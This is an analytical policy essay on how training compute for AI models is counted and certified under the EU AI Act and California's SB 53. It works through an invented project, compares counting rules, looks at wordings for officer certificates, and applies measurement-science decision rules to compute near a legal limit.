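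Erben and colleagues would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. Anyone can train another model on that data, so they see generating it as closer to preparing a dataset than to training. It is also hard to tell from a dataset which model generated it or how many samples the developer rejected. They also don't want to treat a company that makes its own data differently from one that buys it.

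These practical objections have some force, but the proposal fits the EU Act poorly. As Erben and colleagues acknowledge, recital 111 of the Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Generating that data can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the model's pre-training compute budget, though it calls that a relatively extreme case.

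The exclusion also depends on the form of the data. A teacher can supply finished text or, while the student trains, its probabilities for every possible next token. Erben and colleagues count the compute for running the teacher when it supplies probabilities. If the invented project had used the 1.2 to produce probabilities, their total would be 9.7, the same as the Commission's.

The European Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public material. A developer could therefore lower its declared figure by publishing its synthetic data. The invented project's figure would drop from 9.7 to 8.5 with no change to the model. Casper and colleagues exempt open resources too, but suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer released in, say, the six months before it started on the model. The Commission has no such exception.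 Publishing gives the data to competitors, which probably limits how many developers would try this.

### Teacher models

Whether to count the teacher model's training compute makes the largest difference to the total. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the compute. At that ratio, a student could be trained from a 10^26 FLOP teacher with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well under the EU limit. DistilBERT is small and old, so the ratio may not hold for today's models, but distillation is now common. Meta, for example, used a larger model, Behemoth, to help train its smaller Llama 4 models.

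Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned partly from the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 leaves out the compute for training R1.

A teacher above the limit may carry legal duties of its own, but a teacher and student can each fall below the limit even when their combined compute exceeds it. In the invented project, the teacher took 6.0 × 10^24 operations and the student 9.7 × 10^24. Neither exceeds the 10^25 threshold for the EU's presumption, although the developer used 15.7 × 10^24 on the two together.

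The Commission's position appears to have changed during drafting. The AI Office's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, counted activities "directly feeding into" training and did not explicitly exclude teacher training. Casper and colleagues read the draft as counting it, which would have put the invented project at 15.7 or more. But the draft also left out work done before the main pre-training run, which could include training a teacher. The final text excludes teacher training outright, so anyone who now relies on Casper and colleagues' comparison of their principles with the draft will get the EU rule wrong.

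The main argument for leaving teachers out is that nobody knows how much of their compute to assign to each student. Erben and colleagues point out that no reliable method converts a teacher's training compute into an improvement in the student. A developer that rents access to another company's model may not even know how much compute was used to train it. Counting the whole teacher also risks counting it more than once. If one teacher trains three students, the full 6.0 seems to go into each student's figure, and anyone who adds the figures counts the teacher three times. Casper and colleagues leave the treatment of closely related models to others.

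Neither zero nor 6.0 measures the student's gain well, but zero is easier to exploit because a developer can lower the declared figure by moving compute from the student to the teacher.

### Recomputation and abandoned branches

The backward pass uses activations from the forward pass, so a developer that doesn't store them has to repeat some or all of the forward pass. Repeating all of it adds 2 operations per parameter per token to the usual 6, an increase of a third. This would add at most about 2.3 to the 7.0 of pre-training in the invented project. The project added 1.8, so its chips repeated roughly three-quarters of the forward pass.

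The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputed operations because they save memory without making the model more capable. That seems right, since a developer with more memory would get the same model without the extra work. Casper and colleagues worry that such exclusions let developers omit substantial parts of a project. Excluding recomputation doesn't hide any capability, but it makes checking harder. Chip activity includes the repeated work, so an inspector who starts from it needs detailed records to subtract that work.

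Abandoned branches are less clearly defined. The Forum excludes them because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The Commission similarly excludes experiments that help "only through lessons learnt by humans". But a developer could train a branch, use it to generate data for the final model, and still describe it as abandoned. Under the Commission's rule, the compute used to generate the data would count if the data stayed private, but the compute used to train the branch might not.

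Every exclusion also makes the hardware method harder to use. Erben and colleagues warn that the method can't separate techniques that run on the same chips, so they advise regulators not to exclude specific techniques. Their own list of exclusions is hard to reconcile with this advice.

### Merged models and number formats

Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would add up the training compute of all ten and get 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, which gives 10^25, because they think combining models mostly pools existing abilities. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, though they see no evidence that developers do this.

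A different rule applies when a developer merges models by averaging their parameters. If the models share a base, the base's compute counts once and each model's separate training counts in full. If the base took 6.0 units of compute and two models each took another 1.5, the total would be 9.0.

There is more agreement on number formats. The Forum, the Commission, and Erben and colleagues all count an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues explain that the format makes only a marginal difference to capability when the number of operations is the same.

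They then make a suggestion that conflicts with this. For BitNet, a type of model with 1-bit parameters, they suggest that the 6 in the usual formula could fall to 0.16. They divide 6 by 38 because BitNet's operations use about 38 times less energy than 16-bit ones. But using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations. If the invented model were a BitNet and its developer used 0.16, the pre-training figure would fall from 7.0 to 0.19.

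Designs like this may also do much of their arithmetic on integers. The EU Act states its limit in floating-point operations, and the guidelines say only that precision doesn't matter, so it is unclear whether integer operations count. California and New York count both types of operation.

### Safety work

Casper and colleagues exempt from the count work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering child abuse material out of the training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Without the exemption, a developer close to a limit would have a reason to skip this work. The developer would have to justify each exemption it claims in a form others can audit.

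The Commission counts any training that changes the model's parameters, including safety training. It excludes model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Erben and colleagues oppose any exemption for safety training because it can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate.

Safety training probably adds little to the total. Erben and colleagues roughly estimate that the main fine-tuning stage of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and safety training would be only part of that stage. Exempting safety training would therefore rarely change which side of a limit a model falls on. This weakens the case for an exemption, but also means a narrow one would do little harm.

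### What the laws in force say

California's SB 53 settles less about which operations count than the four documents do. According to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, the total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Computing for reinforcement learning most naturally includes rollouts.

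California's law doesn't mention synthetic data, teacher models, abandoned branches or recomputation, and the word "include" doesn't mean its list is complete. Recomputing activations is literally computing for the training run. If the invented project were ten times larger, its pre-training and fine-tuning would total 8.5 × 10^25 operations, below California's limit of 10^26. Adding recomputation would raise the total to 1.03 × 10^26, above the limit.

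California also appears to count a model's earlier training when another company modifies it. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 0.6 × 10^25 of its own. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so the result would be a frontier model under SB 53. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties in the EU only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company in this example used about 6 per cent, so it would not take on those duties.

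California's definition of a frontier model may change. According to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology must recommend any updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, though only the legislature can adopt them. The law requires the department to consider how simple the definition is, how early a developer can apply it, and whether outsiders can check the result. Those criteria favour a rule with few exclusions.

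The EU's counting rule does not seem to have changed in 2026. In May, the European Commission's official page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still listed only the July 2025 version. The AI Office has also published answers to common questions about compute thresholds and modified models, but the summary in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no new counting rule. As of October, the Commission had not asked for a technical standard. It warns in the guidelines that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

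### Certificates without a counting rule

Suppose an officer certifies that the invented model's training compute was 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That figure is correct under the Forum's rule, 12 per cent too low under the Commission's, and 54 per cent too low under Casper and colleagues'. If the officer certifies only that the model stayed below 10^25 FLOP, the statement is true under three of the four rules and false under Casper and colleagues'. Unless the certificate names its counting rule, a reader can't tell whether either statement is true.

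A tolerance doesn't solve this. The EU's 30 per cent margin would cover the gap between 8.5 and 9.7, so a developer could use the wrong rule without anyone noticing, but no reasonable tolerance would cover the gap between 8.5 and 18.5. If the rule isn't named, a dishonest officer might also have a defence, since the officer could pick a favourable reading afterwards.

The same difficulty affects outside checks. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training compute but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, so its figure for the invented model would be 8.5. An inspector who compared that with a certified EU figure of 9.7 would find a discrepancy, although neither side had made a mistake.

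The certificate should name the counting rule and its date, since the rule may change, and state how the developer handled any case the rule doesn't address. It also has to identify the exact model, because versions made from the same base can have different totals, and the Forum recommends that developers report only the best of them in each six-month period.

Casper and colleagues propose backing the figure with an itemized accounting report that regulators can audit. The developer would list each distinct activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. Each entry would give:

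- what the activity was and what it was for
- whether it relied on open resources
- whether the developer did it solely to reduce risk
- what estimates the developer made, and why
- the calculation and the final cost and compute

Cost is included because Casper and colleagues also want a separate spending limit. A developer that buys answers from another company's model knows what it paid for them but may not know how much compute producing them took.

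With such a report, a regulator could recalculate the total under any of the four rules. If the Commission later decided to count teachers, the invented project's figure would rise from 9.7 to 15.7, and nobody would have to reconstruct old records. The report would also reveal a lot about how the developer trains its models, and Casper and colleagues list information security and regulatory burden among the drawbacks. The developer could keep the full report for inspectors and put only the total and the name of the rule on the certificate.

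## What an officer can truthfully certify

Naming the counting rule in a certificate makes clear what the declared figure is meant to measure, but the officer who signs still needs grounds for believing the figure. Those grounds are much stronger for some parts of a compute declaration than for others. The officer can check how many chips the company rented against an invoice, but has no single document to establish that the company never trained anything else.

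### Four kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | Examples | Supporting records | What the officer can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact record | Chips, chip-hours, parameters, tokens | Cluster specifications, invoices, job logs, token logs, model architecture | "The number is X" |
| Bounded estimate | Utilization, total FLOP | Measured utilization, number formats, the calculation and its assumptions | "The number is between X and Y" |
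| Interpretation | Whether an abandoned branch belongs to the model | Diagrams of data flow, list of activities, written reading of the rule | "We counted A and left out B" |
| Negative | No other training run took place | Inventory of all chips and what each one did | "We accounted for Z per cent of our chip-hours and found no other run" |

Erben and colleagues list five things a developer should document for regulators: the cluster specifications for each phase of training, the utilization rates, the calculation with its assumptions, the training time, and the model's architecture. This list covers the records and estimates fairly well, but it omits token counts, which the model method needs and which Erben and colleagues ask for elsewhere in the study. The list helps little with interpretations and hardly at all with negatives, because it covers the declared model and not the company's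 other chips.

The developer doesn't have to submit every log. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half-hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the number of working chips and their utilization. The developer should still keep the detailed logs, because nobody can check an average without them.

Total FLOP is harder to know. Erben and colleagues stress that both calculation methods give only an approximation, partly because drivers and compilers affect which operations a chip performs. If a chip runs two jobs at once, its software can't measure the utilization of each, so the study recommends using the peak speed of the smallest number format. On an H100 running 16-bit training beside an 8-bit job, that doubles the assumed peak speed and could double the estimate. An officer could certify the result as a ceiling, but not as a best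 estimate.

The total is easier to know if the counting rule counts the operations the model's design requires, rather than those the chips performed. Software can add up the required operations, so the officer depends mainly on the token logs and the software being correct.

Before training starts, an officer can certify that the compute figure reflects the company's current plan, but not that the run will follow it. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers support an early notification with the shortest and longest planned training times, the utilization they expect based on small trials, and an estimated rate of hardware failure.

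When the rule leaves a question open, an officer can't certify that the developer's interpretation is accurate, but can disclose what it was. In the invented project, the officer would list both the 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP declared under the Commission's rule and the 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP excluded from that figure, which was used on the teacher, recomputation and abandoned branches.

### Accounting for the other chips

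A developer has to show what the rest of its chips were doing to establish that no other large run took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. The data centre's operator declares what its chips did, inspectors check the claims by re-running some of the work, and the declared total has to be close enough to the chips' capacity that too little is left over for a violation. Ideally, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), declared uses would account for 100 per cent of the compute.

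A company that can't account for a small share of its chip-hours could have used them for a large training run. Suppose it runs 20,000 H100s for a year, or 175 million chip-hours, and can account for 95 per cent of them. At 40 per cent utilization, the other 8.8 million chip-hours are enough for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company could have trained a hidden model above the EU limit. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to account for about 96 per cent of its chip-hours. To rule out one of 10^24, the level at which MIRI's proposed agreement bans training, it would have to account for 99.6 per cent.

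Another difficulty with accounts in FLOP is that the declared number of operations may not match the number the chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. That seems high, since repeating the whole forward pass once adds only a third, but even a third would be a large gap. A developer could report both totals, or do the accounts in chip-hours, which don't depend on how many operations the chips repeated.

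The accounts also depend on the developer labelling its compute honestly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 80 per cent of its compute to run models for users and 20 per cent for training, when the whole facility is working on one large training run. The chip-hours would still add up to 100 per cent, but if utilization were the same throughout, the declared training compute would be a fifth of the true figure.

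An officer can therefore certify what share of the chip-hours the company has accounted for, and that the search found no other run. This is weaker than certifying that no other run took place. The certification also covers only the chips the officer knows about, which may not include chips that a subsidiary or contractor rented elsewhere.

### What each wording commits the signer to

Suppose the officer in the invented project certifies 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and an inspector with better records later finds that the true count under the same rule was 10.1 × 10^24. The figure was 4 per cent too low, and the model is over the EU limit. Whether the officer signed a true statement depends on the wording:

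| Wording | Was the certificate true? |
|---|---|
| The figure "is accurate" | No |
| "Is accurate within 5 per cent under the Commission's rule" | Yes |
| "Fairly presents in all material respects" | Only if an error that hides an excess is immaterial |
| Accurate on a belief formed "after reasonable inquiry" | Yes, if the officer asked the right people and believed the answer |
| The company was in "material compliance" with the reporting rule | Depends on what the rule treats as material |

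An inspector can test the 5 per cent wording with simple arithmetic, but the wording also needs to state which figure the percentage is based on. If the true count is 10 and the declared figure is 7, the declared figure is 30 per cent below the true one, but the true one is 43 per cent above the declared one. The wording also needs to state how sure the officer has to be. If the typical error is 3.2 per cent, as in the error budget for the model method, and the errors follow a bell curve, about one honest figure in eight will miss by more than 5 per cent. A range with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true count would have to be about 6.3 per cent either way.

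The 5 per cent wording also doesn't require the officer to know anything, so a certificate based on a lucky guess would still be true.

The phrase "fairly presents" comes from section 302 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The officer certifies that, as far as the officer knows, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits no material fact whose absence would make it misleading. The officer also certifies that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition "in all material respects". A fact is material, roughly, if it is important enough to affect the judgment of someone relying on the report. The omissions clause would be useful for compute, because an officer who declared 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP but did not mention the 6.0 × 10^24 used on the teacher model might have given a correct figure and still misled the reader.

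"Fairly presents" works in finance because companies share accounting standards. An undated article from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that compute has no generally accepted accounting standard, so officers would have to decide for themselves what was fair. US regulators haven't used the wording to punish small errors. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), by the law firm Carter Ledyard, reports that the cases up to then involved fraud or significant accounting irregularities. *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* (2023), by the law firm BCLP, explains that a US appeals court later treated such certificates as statements of opinion.

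US rules for air-pollution permits put more weight on what the officer did before signing. *Permit applications*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a responsible official to certify, "based on information and belief formed after reasonable inquiry", that the document is true, accurate and complete. An official who signed without asking anyone would be making a false statement even if the figures turned out to be right. A compute certification with this wording would also need to state a range, since the figure is only an estimate.

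Two other parts of the air-pollution rule would suit compute certificates. Applicants must supply the calculations behind their emissions figures and list any activities they left out as too small. A developer who left a minor stage of post-training out of the compute figure would likewise have to list it.

The closest existing model for a compute certificate is probably the certification for US water-pollution permits, in eCFR's *Signatories to permit applications and reports*. The signer states that a system was in place to make sure qualified people gathered and evaluated the information, and that the signer questioned the people who ran the system or collected the data. A chief executive would learn a compute figure in much the same way. A company's signer must be a senior officer, or a plant manager with enough authority to set up the systems that collect the data. For training compute,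 the equivalent of the plant manager might be the head of the team that runs the clusters.

New York's cybersecurity rule for banks, insurers and other financial companies, 23 NYCRR 500.17, requires them to either certify compliance or acknowledge non-compliance by 15 April each year. Before the state's financial regulator amended the rule in 2023, a company that had found any non-compliance couldn't certify, even if the problem was minor or quickly fixed, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?*. A company can now certify "material compliance" if it has enough data and documentation to demonstrate it, according to the insurance trade association Big I New York. Otherwise it must file an acknowledgment that identifies the sections it didn't comply with, describes the problem, and either gives a timetable for fixing it or confirms that the company has already fixed it, according to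 the law firm Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series*.

For compute, "material compliance" would be too vague on its own, because it describes the company's conduct and not the size of an error. The acknowledgment is more useful, because a developer that failed to log its discarded rollouts could admit it, estimate how much they might add to the total, and say when it will start logging them. The regulator would learn more from that than from a doubtful signed figure. Filing an acknowledgment would need to have some negative consequence for developers, though, or they would have less reason to keep good logs.

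### Where the officer's belief comes from

A chief executive can't personally count 10^25 operations, so the officer's belief depends on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent and catch errors in its reports. Section 302 makes the signing officers responsible for these controls. The officers must design the controls so that important information reaches them, and must have evaluated the controls within the 90 days before the report. They must also tell the auditors about significant weaknesses and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. These duties make it harder for an officer to avoid learning about a problem and then rely on the words "based on the officer's knowledge". The regulator's rule, summarised in *Securities and Exchange Commission* by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, also requires companies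 to maintain procedures for recording and processing the information they must disclose.

For compute, useful controls might include:

- automatic logs of chip-hours and tokens that nobody can edit afterwards
- a regular comparison of the logged chip-hours with cloud bills
- a fixed list of conventions, such as which peak speed to use for each chip
- a second calculation by someone outside the training team
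- an inventory of every chip the company owns or rents

Developers could build on existing practices. CSET notes that many large companies already log how much compute each project uses. New York's cybersecurity rule is a precedent for the inventory because it now requires companies to list all their information assets. Cooley recommends recording each asset's owner and location.

Companies often support the officer's signature with sub-certificates, in which more junior employees vouch for the parts of the report they know about. US law doesn't require them, but EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026) reports that 92 per cent of 102 companies surveyed in late 2025 used them. Half the companies had between 11 and 30 signers for each report, and a quarter had more than 50.

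It is less clear how well sub-certificates work. Many of the companies in EY's survey said that the process had rarely or never turned up a concern, which could mean that there was little to find or that people signed without checking. About two-thirds gave every signer the same questionnaire. Lawyers who spoke to Compliance Week, a trade publication, recommend fitting each certificate to what the signer personally knows instead of copying the chief executive's. Sub-certificates may also discourage whistleblowing. In one experiment, people were less inclined to report a superior's fraud when the superior had signed one, apparently because they felt less responsible for reporting it.

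For a compute figure, the head of infrastructure could sign for the chip-hours, the training team for the tokens, and the performance engineers for the utilization and the operations per token. The reinforcement-learning team would sign for the rollouts, including discarded ones, and a lawyer for the reading of the counting rule. Someone also has to sign for the combined calculation, because the total could be wrong even if every sub-certificate were true, for example if the utilization and the peak speed followed different conventions.

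Timing matters more for compute than for accounts. In EY's survey, 79 per cent of companies sent out their questionnaires after the reporting period had ended. If an engineer learns only after training that the certificate needs a count of discarded rollouts, that count may be impossible to recover. The developer should assign the sub-certificates before the run starts, so that each signer knows what to log.

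### How an outsider can test the figure

The easiest test for a regulator is to compare the results of the hardware and model methods. Under the EU Act, the Commission can request the documents it would need. The comparison catches careless errors, but Erben and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations and could make the results agree.

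Cloud companies' billing records can provide evidence that the developer didn't write. They show how many chips each customer used and for how long. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for months was probably training a large model. These records are good evidence of chip-hours, but according to Erben and colleagues they give only an upper bound on the size of a run. A developer can also divide its work among several cloud companies, or belong to the same group as its cloud company. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have trouble demanding the records. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could instead volunteer them as proof of compliance, and an officer who wanted outside support for a certificate could do this today.

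A regulator could also use scaling laws to make a rough estimate of training compute from a model's test scores. Erben and colleagues suggest this for spot checks on models that appear to be well below the limit. The estimate can't be precise, because algorithms keep improving and an outsider doesn't know how advanced the developer's methods were.

Energy use is another possible check, because chips draw more power when they do more work, but the accuracy of the meters may be a problem. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA states an accuracy of plus or minus 5 per cent for power readings on two old generations of chips, but gives no accuracy figure for the energy counter on its A100-generation chip.

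In a 2026 experiment, a researcher tried to estimate FLOP from power readings on a workstation with two NVIDIA V100s, an older data-centre chip. The researcher ran 88 small training workloads that varied in features such as model width, model depth and text length, and used software to count the true number of operations in each. They then repeatedly fitted an estimator to two-thirds of the workloads and tested it on the rest.

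The first version of the estimator used the chips' power, their memory activity and the traffic between them, and had a median error of 15.1 per cent. Using power alone reduced the median error to 12.9 per cent, and a small neural network that used all three signals reduced it to 10.4 per cent. Half the workloads had errors larger than 10.4 per cent even with the neural network, and errors grew when the researcher tried to fool the estimator.

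Results from two old chips may not hold for a cluster of 20,000 new ones. The workloads were short and used random tokens, and the readings came from the chips' own software rather than an independent meter. The researcher also had to calibrate the estimator on workloads whose operation counts were already known. An inspector would need a similar calibration for each type of cluster.

A longer run might not reduce the error much. The estimates were too high for some designs and too low for others, and a real training run mostly uses one design for months, so its error would probably be systematic. An error of 10 per cent is also too large for checking a 5 per cent tolerance. The estimator could still expose a developer who declared a fifth of the true compute, if it worked as well at full scale and the developer didn't tamper with the power use. If the developer did tamper with it, total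 energy would only weakly limit how much computation was possible, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

### An illustrative certificate

The certificate below is for the invented project. It combines a numerical range with the inquiry from the water-pollution certificate and the statement about omissions from Sarbanes–Oxley. No law or agreement uses this wording, and the share of chip-hours is invented too. The range extends past 10^25 FLOP, so the officer doesn't certify that the model is below the EU limit.

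In an illustrative certificate, an officer declares that training Model X, version 1.0, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, counted under the European Commission guidelines of July 2025 as they apply to the limit of 10^25 FLOP. The officer gives a range of 9.1 to 10.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with an estimated 95 per cent chance of containing the true count under this rule. In units of 10^24 FLOP, the declared figure includes pre-training (7.0), fine-tuning with rollouts (1.5) and private synthetic data (1.2), and excludes training the teacher model (6.0), recomputed activations (1.8) and abandoned branches (1.0). The officer states that the company has accounted for 99 per cent of the chip-hours on hardware it owned or rented during the project, and that the officer knows of no other training that this rule would add to the declared figure. Having questioned the people who recorded and calculated these amounts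 and read their signed statements, the officer certifies a belief that the certificate is true and complete within the stated range and omits nothing that would make it misleading.

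## Testing an uncertain figure against a fixed limit

An officer who certifies 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, with a range of 9.1 to 10.3 × 10^24, has told the regulator about as much as the records allow. The regulator still has to treat the model as either over or under the EU limit of 10^25, so it needs a decision rule, set in advance, for comparing an uncertain figure with a fixed limit. The tolerances that regulators, industry and researchers have written down so far don't provide one.

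### Three tolerances with different purposes

| Tolerance | Proposed or set by | What it compares | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | Frontier Model Forum | A simplified calculation with the full one | Deciding which small terms a developer can leave out |
| 30 per cent | European Commission | The reported estimate with the true count | Deciding whether an estimation method is good enough |
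| Tenfold | Erben and colleagues | A developer's two estimates with each other | Deciding whether to suspect non-compliance |

The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent. Its examples include ignoring the embedding table, normalization steps, and the small networks that choose the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. Leaving these out always lowers the figure, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. The allowance is fairly tight. For Llama 3.1 405B, ignoring attention would already use up more than 5 per cent. (Accountants have a 5 per cent rule of thumb too, but theirs is about whether an error matters to investors.)

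The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. The combined error from omitted terms, wrong utilization figures and uncertain forecasts must stay within that margin. In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the margin on the grounds that precise estimates are difficult to get, for example before training is complete. But the same margin applies to a final figure based on full records, which should be much more accurate.

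The tenfold test checks a developer's estimates for consistency, not accuracy. Erben and colleagues also suggest that reporting standards could include an allowed margin of error, but they don't give a number.

A developer can pass all three tests and still report a figure below the limit when the true count is above it. Suppose training a model took 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer reports 9.9 × 10^24 because it assumed too low a utilization. The developer passes because it left out no terms, the true count is only 29 per cent above the reported one, and its two estimates differ by well under a factor of 10.

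### The gap in the EU clause

If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and the figure could be wrong by 30 per cent either way, the true count could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so it could exceed the EU limit of 10^25. The same is true of any reported figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. If the reported figure is between 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true count could be under the limit.

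The guidelines don't explicitly say who bears the risk that a model's true compute is over the limit when its estimate is under, but their instructions on notification in effect place that risk on the public. A provider has to estimate its compute before the main training run. If the estimate meets the limit, the provider notifies the Commission. If not, it keeps monitoring its actual and expected use. The provider compares the limit with the estimate itself, not the top of the margin, so a provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 has no clear duty to notify.

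Under another passage in the European Commission's guidelines, however, a provider may have to notify before training is complete if it can reasonably foresee that the limit is "reasonably likely to be met". A provider that estimates 9.9 × 10^24, with nearly even odds of being over the limit, arguably can foresee that. The Commission doesn't attach a probability to the phrase, but it tells providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so it could at least find out how close the estimate was to the limit and how uncertain it was.

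The guidelines also put the burden of proof on a provider that disputes the presumption of high-impact capabilities. This rule doesn't settle who has to prove what the count was.

The margin doesn't move the limit either. The Act's presumption depends on how much computation the provider used, not on how much it reported. The guidelines say that if a provider fails to notify, its duties run from the moment the model met the legal condition. A provider that honestly reported 8 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25 would therefore have followed the guidance on estimates but, on a plain reading, still have neglected its duties. It is unclear whether the Commission would fine it. Following the guidelines gives no formal protection because they aren't binding. The European Parliament's briefing notes that only harmonised standards create a presumption of conformity.

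Rounding can also make a figure above the limit appear not to exceed it. The guidelines call for two significant figures in a notification, so 1.04 × 10^25 becomes 1.0 × 10^25, which is not "greater than" the limit. Providers should compare the unrounded figure with the limit and round it afterwards.

### Decision rules from metrology

Metrology, the science of measurement, has standard rules for such cases. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the limit on the true value from the acceptance limit, which is the limit on the measured value. The two limits can differ, and the interval between them is called a guard band.

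With *simple acceptance*, the two limits are the same, so any declared figure up to 10^25 would count as under the limit. The rule is also called "shared risk", because both sides bear the consequences of wrong decisions. If the measured value is very close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50 per cent. People who use this rule therefore usually cap the uncertainty as well. For example, officials checking a measuring instrument may require the uncertainty of the check to be no more than a third of the instrument's largest allowed error.

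The EU's approach looks like simple acceptance with a 30 per cent cap, except that the provider judges for itself whether it meets the cap. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify reported training compute.

Under *guarded acceptance*, the acceptance limit is stricter than the real limit, and is commonly set two standard uncertainties below it. (A standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the possible true values, roughly the typical error.) With that margin, an item that passes has at most a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding the real limit.

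With *guarded rejection*, the acceptance limit is looser than the real one, so that nobody is penalised without clear evidence. In OIML's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2 per cent on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9 per cent sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue tickets only from 107 km/h. In another example, a laboratory tests farm animals for a banned steroid, with a threshold of 2.00 micrograms per litre because some animals produce it naturally. The laboratory treats a sample as suspect from 2.37 micrograms per litre, when it is 95 per cent sure of an excess, and then runs a second test to confirm.

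A guard band reduces one kind of mistake, either accepting bad items or rejecting good ones, but increases the other. In the guide's example of a factory that makes electrical resistors, 90 out of 100 meet the specification. Inspection with a narrow guard band accepts only about one bad resistor, but it also rejects seven good ones.

### The chance that a model is over the limit

Applying these rules to compute requires an assumption about how the errors behave. A reasonable choice is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the true count follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the declared figure. Training compute is a product of several inputs, so errors tend to multiply, and under this distribution the true count is as likely to be double the declared figure as half of it. Suppose also that the regulator has no other information about the true count. The guide's formula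 for an upper limit then becomes

chance of an excess = 1 − Φ(ln(limit ÷ declared figure) ÷ u)

where u is the standard uncertainty, written as a decimal, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For a declared figure at 90 per cent of the limit, the logarithm is 0.105. If the uncertainty is 15 per cent, the limit is 0.105 ÷ 0.15 = 0.70 standard deviations away, and 24 per cent of the curve lies beyond it.

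| Declared figure, as a share of the limit | Chance of an excess at 5% uncertainty | At 15% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 42% | 47% | 49% |
| 95% | 15% | 37% | 43% |
| 90% | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| 80% | Under 0.01% | 7% | 23% |
| 70% | Under 0.01% | 1% | 12% |

The table shows another gap in the EU clause, which doesn't specify how often an estimate has to fall within the margin. If 30 per cent is the standard uncertainty, a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP has a 23 per cent chance of being over the limit. If the margin is meant to cover about 95 per cent of cases, the standard uncertainty is closer to 15 per cent and the chance falls to 7 per cent.

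The same formula gives the size of the guard bands:

| Uncertainty | Highest figure to accept, for at most a 5% chance of an excess | Lowest figure to reject, to be 95% sure of an excess | To be 99.9% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% of the limit | 109% | 117% |
| 15% | 78% | 128% | 159% |
| 30% | 61% | 164% | 253% |

Guarded acceptance gives developers a reason to keep good records. A developer that cuts its uncertainty from 30 to 5 per cent can declare up to 92 per cent of the limit instead of 61, or about half as much compute again. Under simple acceptance it would gain nothing. But developers with poor measurements can fail the test even when their models are under the limit. With 30 per cent uncertainty, a model whose true count is 70 per cent of the limit would fail about two times in three.

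Developers need this much care only near a limit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests they can start with a rough method and use the result to decide whether a more precise one is worthwhile. *Thomson* (2026), a report on two language models, estimates that the larger one took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the chips had run at their full theoretical peak throughout, the total would still have been only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 per cent of the EU limit, so no error in the utilization figure could put the model over it. This test is less useful for larger models. A run at 40 per cent utilization would pass only if its true total were under 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

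*Thomson* describes a uniform utilization of 30 per cent as "conservative", but using measured utilization made the total about 2.2 times higher. Assuming a low utilization is incautious when testing whether a model exceeds a limit, because it lowers the compute estimate.

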